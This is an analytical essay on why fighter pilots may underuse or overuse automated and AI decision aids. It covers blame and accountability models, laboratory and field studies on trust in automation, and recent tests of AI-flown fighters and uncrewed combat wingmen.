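The Air Force's *General Flight Rules* (2015) made the pilot in command, "regardless of rank", responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. The manual that replaced those rules, *Flight Operations* (2022), assigns the same responsibility, according to Bordenave's *Aircraft Commander* (2024). Bordenave is writing for transport crews, whose commanders are also responsible for their passengers' welfare. The American civil rule, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Responsibility and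 Authority of the Pilot in Command*, is nearly identical. It lets a pilot break other flight rules in an emergency that needs immediate action, though the regulator may then ask for a written report.

These rules assign no responsibility to an automated aid. A pilot who has the authority to ignore an aid's advice is also responsible for accepting it.

Pilots also remain responsible for the weapons they release, so even if a controller on the ground clears an attack, the pilot has to make sure that the target is correct and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. In 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 pilot, killed four Canadian soldiers when he bombed their night exercise in Afghanistan. His defenders argued that commanders had not told the pilots about the exercise. The Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, fined him and reprimanded him. His case shows that a failure elsewhere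 in the system may do little to help the person who releases the bomb, although no automated aid misled Schmidt. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that with AI, too, accountability means a human has to answer for what happens.

After a serious accident, the Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety investigation aims to prevent a repeat, and the service can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak freely. A separate accident investigation produces the public report, and commanders can use the evidence it gathers when deciding on discipline. Investigators do not always fault a pilot for overriding automation, and those who examined the Reaper crash at Kanoya did not.

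Accidents are rare, but fighter pilots debrief after almost every flight. In a US squadron, the flight leader typically replays the recordings, picks out the moments that decided the result, and traces each error to its source. The pilot may have misread the situation, made a bad decision, or carried out a good one badly. Rank is supposed to count for little, and leaders are expected to admit their own mistakes. If a pilot blames an error on a wrong answer from the aid, the obvious next question is why the pilot believed it.

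Debriefs can also improve calibration, because they show pilots the right answers, which the overconfident pilot in the radar example never saw. Whether debriefs increase or reduce disuse probably depends on how a squadron treats the two kinds of mistake.

### How much blame it takes

In that example the aid is right 90% of the time and the pilot 80%. They disagree about 26 contacts in every 100, and the aid is right about 18 of those (69%). Suppose the pilot knows all this, so their trust and self-confidence are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that an error the pilot makes using their own judgment brings them 1 unit of blame, and an error they make by following the aid brings *k* units.

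Following the aid in all 26 disagreements leads to 8 errors and costs the pilot 8*k*. Overriding it every time leads to 18 errors and costs 18. Overriding is therefore cheaper for the pilot when

8*k* > 18, or *k* > 2.25.

If *k* is 3, for instance, the pilot receives 24 units of blame for following the aid and 18 for overriding it. Overriding reduces the pilot's blame by a quarter, but the air force gets 20 wrong identifications per 100 contacts instead of 10. (Both blame totals include the two contacts that the pilot and the aid both get wrong, for which the pilot receives the same blame either way.) This is disuse without any mistrust, and a pilot interviewed about the aid would only praise it.

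The threshold is the aid's odds of being right divided by the pilot's. With *a* for the aid's accuracy and *p* for the pilot's, it is

*k* = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Here the odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, a ratio of 2.25. The thresholds for the same pilot with better and worse aids are as follows.

| Accuracy of the aid | How often the aid is right when they disagree | Pilot overrides if *k* is above |
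|---|---|---|
| 85% | 59% | 1.42 |
| 90% | 69% | 2.25 |
| 95% | 83% | 4.75 |
| 99% | 96% | 24.75 |

Blame most discourages pilots from using aids that are only a little better than they are, as first versions often are. It also affects the best pilots most, because a higher *p* lowers the threshold. If a squadron blamed everyone by the same rule, its most skilled pilots could override an aid that its weaker pilots followed, and the squadron might wrongly attribute this to pride.

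The calculation assumes that the pilot cares only about blame, but most pilots also mind the mistake itself. If the pilot minds it by an amount *h*, which is the same however the mistake came about, the threshold for *k* rises to 2.25 + 1.25*h*. The threshold is 3.5 if the mistake matters as much to the pilot as the ordinary blame for it, and 14.75 if it matters ten times as much. Blame should therefore distort routine decisions and training exercises more than decisions on which the pilot believes lives depend.

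The chance that an error will be discovered also matters. DKI APCSS points out that AI systems can keep detailed records of the information behind a decision, which makes responsibility easier to trace. But if a squadron discovers every error pilots make by following the aid and only half of those they make on their own, it reaches the threshold by punishing the first kind only 1.125 times as harshly as the second.

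### When overriding is what gets punished

Blame can also fall mainly on the pilot who overrides. A pilot might identify one kind of contact correctly 95% of the time, while the aid is still correct 90% of the time. They disagree on about 14 of every 100 such contacts, and the pilot is right on about 9.5 of those and the aid on about 4.5, so the pilot should override. But if an error made by overriding brings the pilot more than 2.11 times as much blame as an error made by following (9.5/4.5), the pilot can expect less blame by following the aid, and gets 90 contacts right instead of 95. The pilot would then be misusing the aid, by relying on it too much, without overtrusting it.

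An air force that tried to eliminate disuse by punishing every mistaken override would encourage pilots to follow the aid when it is more accurate, but would also risk making them follow it when they know more about the contact.

Pilots' use of advice probably also depends on whether the aid is advising them to shoot or to hold fire. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. A pilot may kill a friend by wrongly accepting the label "hostile" or by wrongly rejecting the label "friendly". Wrongly rejecting "hostile" may let an enemy go. If squadrons blame people in the way this research suggests, pilots are likely to doubt advice to shoot and readily accept advice to hold fire. Someone who studied only advice to shoot would conclude that pilots distrusted the aid.

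In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy disciplined nobody for the shootdown.

In October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the aircraft's targeting system first pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description of their target and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the description. They had some reason to doubt the system because it had already failed once that night. The military disciplined 16 people, including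 a general, but brought no criminal charges. Those disciplined had made many other mistakes, so it is impossible to say how much of the punishment was for disregarding the equipment.

### Accountability in the laboratory

Most experiments on accountability and automation have looked at misuse. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied this for several years with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the monitor was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

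On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they believed that the monitor was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They under-trusted the machine and misused it at once. (They still did better overall than the students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.)

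In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students missed fewer events and obeyed fewer wrong instructions when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result in a simulated combat identification task. The 52 students had an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

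Pilots responded differently. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

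One plausible reason is that professional pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, such instructions would add even less for fighter pilots, who are debriefed constantly. But the researchers found the link with felt accountability only when they went back over their results, and pilots who feel accountable may simply be more careful people.

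None of this shows that accountability makes people use good advice. The two errors Skitka and Mosier counted both come from relying too much on a machine. A person who ignored the machine altogether would make neither. A pilot who checks every recommendation will catch more bad ones, but may run out of time to act on good ones.

### Looking less able for using help

Experiments on how people judge colleagues come closer to measuring *k*. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments on how people rate doctors. In the first two, students imagined being a patient with a possible broken ankle or blood clot. They read about a doctor who used no computer aid, an unspecified aid, or an aid from a prestigious medical centre, then rated the doctor. The third experiment repeated the comparison with 74 real patients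 in a clinic's waiting room. Each time, participants rated the diagnostic ability of the doctor who used no aid highest.

In the fourth experiment, 131 medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or defied one by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it advised. The students again rated the doctor who used no aid most highly. Defying the aid did not restore the doctor's reputation, so simply consulting it seems to have lowered the students' opinion. A pilot whose colleagues thought this way would best protect his or her reputation by leaving the aid switched off.

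The penalty extends to AI in office work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, three of which are described in an earlier summary, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024). In the first, people expected colleagues to think them less competent, less diligent and lazier if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, other people did judge AI users that way, even compared with employees who had help from other sources. In the third, a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that she began the work after talking to employees who were hesitant about AI because of the social dynamics rather than problems with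 its output.

Technical experts judge one another in a similar way. For *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to review the same code. Reviewers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

These experiments measure what observers think, but a worker might accept a slightly lower opinion in return for better results. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether people use AI less because of what observers think. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers for a half-hour job sorting images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would review their results, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay. For some workers, the specialist saw only how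 accurate their final answers were, while for others the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had instructions to judge them on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task, again with AI.

Workers adopted the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept. Distrust of the AI can't explain this disuse, because the groups differed only in what the specialist could see.

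Almog then asked workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasise. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used AI, the share who chose "confidence in their judgment" more than doubled. So they seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled. Fighter pilots prize confidence too, which suggests they might share this fear.

The workers had some reason to worry. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate others, they marked down a worker slightly more for adopting three extra recommendations than for one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on the other worker's accuracy. This penalty differs from *k* because it applies even when the machine is right. If each adoption is penalized a third as much as an error, following the aid reduces the total penalty only when the aid is right in more than two thirds of disagreements.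 The aid in the radar example, at 69%, is barely above that threshold. An aid that was right in 65% of disagreements would still be right more often than the pilot, but a perfectly calibrated pilot who faced this penalty would override it.

### Two kinds of accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students used automation better when they had to answer for their results, however they reached them. Almog's workers all had to answer for their results too, but they used automation worse when the evaluator could see how much they had relied on it. A squadron can therefore hold its pilots strictly to account without causing disuse, so long as it treats a wrong identification the same whether or not the pilot relied on the aid.

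That may be hard to arrange. Almog's evaluators had clear instructions to judge only accuracy, and workers still held back from using the advice. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good records on the platform did not help either. Debriefs are designed to make everything visible, and if squadrons stopped recording what the aid recommended, pilots would lose the evidence they need to judge how much to trust it.

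The social penalty for using an aid may also be smaller among pilots than among freelancers. A freelancer gets one short review from a stranger, while members of a squadron fly together for months or years and have better evidence of one another's judgement. Pilots also have a reason to accept a colleague's use of a good aid, since without it they lose fights and sometimes friends. And nobody looks weak for using equipment that everyone has to use. For example, the F-16 pilots whose checklist required them to confirm that Auto-GCAS was on revealed nothing about their confidence by leaving it on. The penalty should be largest for an optional aid that does something pilots believe a good pilot can do alone. Such an aid should also pose the strongest threat to professional identity, so a pilot who refuses it may be protecting a self-image, a reputation or both.

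### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, though, the human operator protects the technological system and its makers.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish traces the accident to the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certification process covered. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her conclusion that, since the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the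 human pilot". (The French investigators did put the pilots' actions at the centre of their account, but they also criticised training and the way the cockpit presented information.)

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that operators get blamed because their failure to step in is the easiest part of an accident to see, and because they are often the easiest people to sue. It proposes asking whether the role demanded too much of them or made conflicting demands, as it might if a pilot had to supervise an aid while doing a full-time job, but it does not conclude that operators are always innocent. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) treats the Kunduz attack as a military example of blame falling on operators, on the grounds that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems and procedures behind it. The example is less clear-cut because a general was among those disciplined,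 although punishing a senior officer is different from admitting that the system was at fault.

Experiments on self-driving cars give Elish only partial support. In the three studies in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people put substantial blame on machine drivers, often as much as on human drivers in the same role. When a human and a machine shared control and only one made a mistake, people blamed that one, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews later work. One study found that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control, but still assign them some responsibility. Another found that people hold manufacturers and governments more responsible for a crash when the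 car drove itself.

For most cockpit aids, the relevant case is shared control, where the aid makes a mistake and the pilot makes a second one by accepting it. These results suggest that the pilot would get more than an even share of the blame.

Elish's argument alone does not explain why a well-calibrated pilot would override a better aid. If the pilot is blamed as much for the aid's mistakes as for his or her own, *k* is 1, and the pilot should still choose whichever course leads to fewer mistakes. In the radar example, overriding the aid makes sense only if *k* is above 2.25, so observers would have to blame the pilot for trusting the machine as well as for the mistake itself. The crumple zone does explain why a pilot might resent an aid or argue against buying it, since the aid exposes the pilot to blame for errors that somebody else built in.

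If observers blame the machine instead, *k* falls below 1 and the danger is misuse. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering professor, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids can weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility and so erode accountability. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong. The pilot who is right 95% of the time would find it more comfortable to follow the aid that is right 90% of the time only if *k* were below about 0.47.

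### What officers say and do

Researchers who survey military officers mostly ask whether they trust or accept AI, and seldom ask whom they would blame for its mistakes. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of Finnish officers on a general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that humans stayed involved in the decisions. By keeping humans involved, this arrangement could leave the officers or their subordinates to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

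*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in imaginary AI systems that differed in nine respects, including precision, purpose and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when a human kept some control and when international rules governed its use. Lushenko suggests that broad oversight may appeal to officers partly because it spreads accountability for unintended harm, such as civilian deaths. Officers might also think that regulated systems are safer, so the survey can't confirm Lushenko's explanation.

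In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), officer cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to strike when civilians were at risk. The cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, yet an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the morally difficult situations. Cadets who feel less responsible may have a weaker reason to refuse advice, but their feelings in an experiment may have little to do with how a commander would judge them afterwards.

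Dobos and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and asked them to shoot only if they identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those an AI system would add, and the design called for equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. The researchers suggest that the trainees were confident in their own eyesight. Ignoring the labels would be disuse only if they were more reliable than the trainees, and a trainee would have been right to ignore labels that were wrong half the time.

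A squadron could measure its own *k* with a fairly small study. Researchers would give experienced pilots written accounts of the same mistaken identification, differing only in whether the pilot had followed an aid. They would ask how serious the error was and whether the respondents would want that pilot as a wingman. A second pair of accounts, in which the pilot either overrode a correct aid or had no aid, would show how pilots judge a mistaken override.

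## AI advisers, AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen

By December 2026, air forces were testing AI that recommends tactics, AI that flies the pilot's own aircraft, and AI that flies an uncrewed wingman. A pilot may have good reason to refuse one of these but not another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to others. For example, the worry that a decision aid will undermine its user's judgement barely applies to a drone that carries extra missiles to wherever the pilot sends it.

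### From the dogfights of 2023 to the Gripen

In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none in a simulator. The contest was part of Air Combat Evolution, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The AI had perfect information about where its opponent was, which no real fighter has, and it took head-on gun shots that training rules forbid human pilots to take.

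DARPA and the Air Force's Test Pilot School then put AI into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 it fought a crewed fighter over the Californian desert, though the Air Force would not say who won. Niles reports in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* that the AI began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to passes at 1,200 miles per hour, less than half a mile from the other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but in 21 test flights they never had to take over.

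Those 21 flights provide little evidence of how safe such software is over the long run. If each flight had a 13% chance of needing a takeover, there would be about a 5% chance of completing 21 flights without one (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 flights without a takeover. A safety pilot who doesn't take over has also judged only that the aircraft is flying safely, and an aircraft can fly safely while losing a fight.

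Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told reporters that the project was about more than dogfighting, a hard problem that let the team start testing AI in the air. Later work has mostly moved to combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and fight with missiles.

In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights with a pilot aboard. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D.

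Centaur was therefore both an AI pilot and an AI adviser. In an unusual division of work, it flew the aircraft and chose the moment to shoot, while the pilot decided whether to shoot. The Navy's Precision Landing Mode makes the approach easier, but the pilot still flies it. Pilots should like Centaur's arrangement much less than the Navy's if they mainly want to keep their hands on the controls, but they may not mind it if they mainly want authority over weapons.

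### The wingmen American pilots are getting

In June 2026 the US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, report that the drones are mainly for air superiority, meaning control of the sky, and have a combat radius of 700 nautical miles. The Air Force keeps the price secret but says it is meeting its target of about a third of the cost of an F-35, or under $30 million each. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are still competing to supply the software that flies them.

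The drones have progressed quickly since then. In July an Anduril YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. During the summer, F-35s and other fighters flew beside the drones without controlling them. In early October an F-22 pilot became the first fighter pilot to direct one of the programme's aircraft in flight, a YFQ-44A. According to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, the pilot gave high-level tactical directives and the drone's software carried them out, in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

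Several drones flew in formation for the first time in November and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. They used Hivemind software from Shield AI, which had earlier bought the company whose program won the 2020 simulator contest. Singsit (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics drone, the YFQ-42A, had launched a missile from its internal bay by early December.

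The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A are also joining crewed fighters in Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF*, calls it their first large-scale exercise with crewed aircraft. Very few pilots have therefore directed one of these drones from a cockpit, and nobody has done it in a war.

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that a human operator will make every decision to release a weapon. The announcement also quotes General Dale White saying that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the pilot decides to shoot and the drone carries out the steps, but how much the pilot decides depends on the parameters. A pilot who approves one missile against one radar contact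 makes a specific judgement, while one who approves shots at anything hostile in a large area leaves most of the judgement to the software and will probably still have to answer for the result.

Europe's plans are less settled. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to combine a new crewed fighter with drones and a network linking them. France and Germany agreed to drop the joint fighter in June 2026 because Dassault and Airbus could not work together, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). A German official said that the network, which he called the project's "actual core", would continue. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing another fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) lists joining that programme and buying more F-35s among Germany's options. Most European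 pilots will therefore wait some time for a crewed fighter designed from the start to lead drones.

### Why lessons from older automation may not carry over

Auto-GCAS has an unusually clear job, and pilots and engineers agree about what counts as success. Because terrain is fixed, engineers could test the system over real ground and expect it to behave in much the same way in service. An AI that fights faces opponents who move and try to deceive it, so engineers can't expect it to behave in service as it did in tests, and pilots and engineers don't agree about what counts as success.

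A combat aid's reliability depends on the enemy. Suppose an aid identifies 90% of radar contacts correctly in exercises and a pilot identifies 80%, but a real enemy has learned to imitate friendly aircraft in a way that fools the aid more than the pilot. If the aid's accuracy falls to 70% and the pilot's to 75%, the aid is right in only 44% of their disagreements, and the pilot should override it. The enemy's tricks could equally fool the pilot more, which would strengthen the case for the aid, and nobody knows before the war which will happen.

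When no one has measured how well an aid performs against a real enemy, a cautious pilot and an eager one may both be making reasonable guesses. Its record in exercises is still evidence, and a pilot who ignores it altogether is probably making a mistake, but nobody can say exactly how much trust is warranted.

Tactical advice is also harder to check afterwards than the identification of a radar contact. Someone can usually find out whether a contact was hostile or friendly, but if an adviser recommends turning north and the pilot turns south, surviving does not show that the advice was bad. Even a large advantage is hard for a pilot to notice. If an aid's tactics won 60% of evenly matched fights and a pilot's own tactics won 50%, one would need about 390 fights with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No pilot gets that many in a career.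 A simulator can run them in a day, but only against an enemy that behaves as its programmers expected.

This makes it easy for a pilot to judge an AI adviser by a few memorable fights, or by what other pilots say about it. It also makes disuse hard to prove if a commander suspects that pilots are rejecting good tactical advice out of pride.

Older machines failed in ways that crews could learn, as Phantom crews learned not to rely on the Sparrow missile at short range. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system which adapts to its surroundings and decides on incomplete information will rarely be fully predictable. Developers can freeze the software before a flight so that it doesn't learn in the air, but it may still fail in a situation that looks ordinary to a person. The software will also change between flights. While three companies compete to supply the programs for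 the American drones, a pilot could fly beside the same type of aircraft in March and June and find that it behaves differently, so experience with one version is only a rough guide to the next.

Following research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood also distinguishes "performance trust", the belief that something is capable and reliable, from "moral trust", the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A targeting program could find enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them. A pilot who refused its advice for that reason would not be disputing its accuracy, and might not be defending a professional identity either. Studies that measure trust with a single score can't detect this kind of refusal, and better accuracy figures from the air force would not address the pilot's objection.

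An AI tactical adviser also does more of the work that pilots prize. By the time of the F-15, skill had come to mean understanding the whole fight and deciding what to do, which is the work such an adviser takes on. If pilots resist automation because it threatens their professional identity, they are likely to resist the adviser more than they resisted the radar, even if it works, and to object much less to an AI that sorts radio frequencies.

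### When one drone in four is unreliable

In laboratory experiments, people who see one unreliable device often lose trust in similar devices that are working properly. Researchers call this the "pull-down effect". Joseph Lyons, whose team analysed test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS, has also studied it. If fighter pilots behaved this way, a single faulty drone could lead them to under-use a whole formation.

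Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, describes how Lyons and colleagues tested this in a realistic cockpit simulator. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired and some serving, each flew six scenarios with four uncrewed wingmen. The pilots had previously flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. In each scenario, they watched the drones for errors, reported any odd behaviour, and picked one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included one unreliable drone. Each pilot therefore judged 24 drones, of which four were unreliable, 12 worked properly alongside an unreliable one, and eight were in scenarios where every drone worked properly.

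The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when an unreliable one was flying with them. Their trust attached to the particular drone, so in Lee and See's terms it had good specificity. The unreliable drones increased the pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload in dealing with it. The researchers had given some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart, but it had no clear effect. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about those differences.

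On this evidence, pilots did not extend their distrust of a bad drone to good ones, but Lyons stressed that the sample was small. With 13 people, a test comparing each pilot's average ratings in the two conditions would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about three times in five. The instructions may also have led pilots to judge the drones one at a time, because the researchers asked them to look for errors in each one. A pilot busy with an enemy might form a rougher impression of the whole group.

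There is also a question of whether pilots ought to have lost some trust in the others. If one drone has a broken sensor, its fault says nothing about its neighbours. If all four run the same software, it may say a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software version has a 90% chance of being good, with errors in 2% of tasks, and a 10% chance of being bad, with errors in 20%. Before the flight, a pilot should expect any drone to fail 3.8% of the time. After one drone makes an error on its first task, the chance that the version is bad rises to

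(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.53,

and the pilot should now expect the other three to fail about 11.5% of the time. In that case the pull-down effect is good reasoning, and pilots who resisted it would be over-trusting three drones. Real pilots would need to know, or guess quickly, whether they were seeing a broken part or a flaw in the program.

### When the drones speak with one voice

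In Scielzo and Lin's experiment for CAE, pilots and novices used four drones to hunt for air-defence sites. The results were less reassuring than Lyons's, perhaps because the participants saw different information. In Lyons's simulator, participants could see which drone had made an error. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, they saw one merged confidence score for each possible target, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. They could also check each drone's data, but this took extra time. After each decision, a report showed whether they had hit a real target or a decoy.

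Participants' trust hardly changed when the system's recommendations got better or worse partway through a mission, so they trusted an improved system too little and a worsened one too much. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that pilots tend to distrust such systems.

That interpretation needs some care, because the main comparison used trust averaged over whole missions. A mission with three bad recommendations and two good ones would look rather like a mission with five bad ones, even if trust had begun to recover. The paper's design table and results section also give different orders for the good and bad recommendations in two of the four missions.

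The experiment also found that trust did not carry over meaningfully from one mission to the next. This weakens the concern that pilots who first work with a drone while it is still faulty will under-trust it for years. Scielzo and Lin suggest that the system's accuracy varied so unpredictably that participants judged it afresh on each mission, and that a consistently good or bad system might leave a more lasting impression. A squadron's drones would probably be more consistent than the system in the experiment, so pilots' early impressions of them may last longer.

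Participants' stated trust only loosely matched what they did. During the flight, they entered trust ratings on a tablet, which prompted them if they hadn't entered one for 45 seconds. These ratings had no significant relationship with how often they followed recommendations or how accurately they identified targets. Scores from a trust questionnaire after each mission correlated with following recommendations at 0.48 and with accuracy at 0.41. A correlation of 0.48 means that trust accounted for only about 23% of the variation in how often people complied (0.48²). These correlations pool pilots with novices and treat each person's several missions as separate cases, so they are weak evidence about how any one pilot would behave.

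A heavy workload could keep people from using automation they trust. In half of the missions, apparently harmless fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. In one of those missions, participants who felt more burdened followed fewer of the drones' recommendations and identified targets less accurately. They may have lacked the time to deal with the tablet. If so, training them to trust AI would not have helped.

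### A route planner for French pilots

*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, by Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, describes a French Air Force study of a "path solver", a program that works out a route for the aircraft. The researchers put operational fighter pilots in a simulated combat mission with the program running, and gave more weight to what the pilots did than to what they said they felt. They analysed cases where pilots trusted the program too little or too much, aiming to find the causes and turn them into rules for designing cockpits.

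Pilots could trust the same program too much or too little, which suggests that fighter pilots do not have a single attitude to machines. The researchers also looked for causes that designers could fix, such as how the program presents its answer. This is a sensible place to start, because changing a display takes much less time than changing an air force's culture.

A route is also easier to judge than most tactical advice, because its fuel use and time within range of known enemy radars can be calculated. A pilot who rejects the program's route for one that uses more fuel and keeps the aircraft within radar range for longer is probably under-using the program, unless the pilot has information that the program lacks. Experimenters can check for this in a simulator, where they control what the pilot knows.

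### When AI is flying the aircraft

A pilot whose aircraft is flying itself in a fight has to decide how closely to watch it, since looking at the autopilot means looking away from the enemy. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system designed to direct pilots' attention and help them divide it better. DARPA partly funded the work through the same programme as the X-62A dogfights. Participants flew in a real aircraft through air combat manoeuvres, with an autonomous agent simulated to be in control. They felt the forces of a real fight while doing combat tasks other than flying. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and head movements, and measured their workload, performance and trust. With the system, participants did their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload than without it.

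Trust rose in the experiment, which is an improvement only if it had been too low before. The experiment did not establish whether participants under-trusted or over-trusted the autopilot. Their better task performance is the more persuasive result because it suggests that they used their time well. But an attention system that made pilots comfortable with a poor autopilot would also raise their trust, and might raise their scores on other tasks until the autopilot made a serious mistake.

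Some of the clearest behavioural evidence comes from tests of a light aircraft. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 200 hours of tests in Canada in which a two-seat aircraft taxied, took off, cruised and landed by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers watched the recordings and estimated how much they had trusted the system at each point. None took part as a fighter pilot, and people's memories of their own trust aren't very reliable, but the recordings also showed what their hands were doing.

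During takeoff, the pilot held a hand over the switch that disconnected the system, then moved the hand away during cruise. Wang and colleagues explain that riskier situations require more trust, and pilots take over when they have less trust than the situation requires. A pilot whose level of trust hasn't changed can therefore leave the system alone at one moment and override it the next.

Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the system accelerated and braked too gently for them. The engineers thought it was working as designed, but the pilots were impatient to get on with the test. Taking over had very little to do with safety, and it made sense if they had not come to test taxiing.

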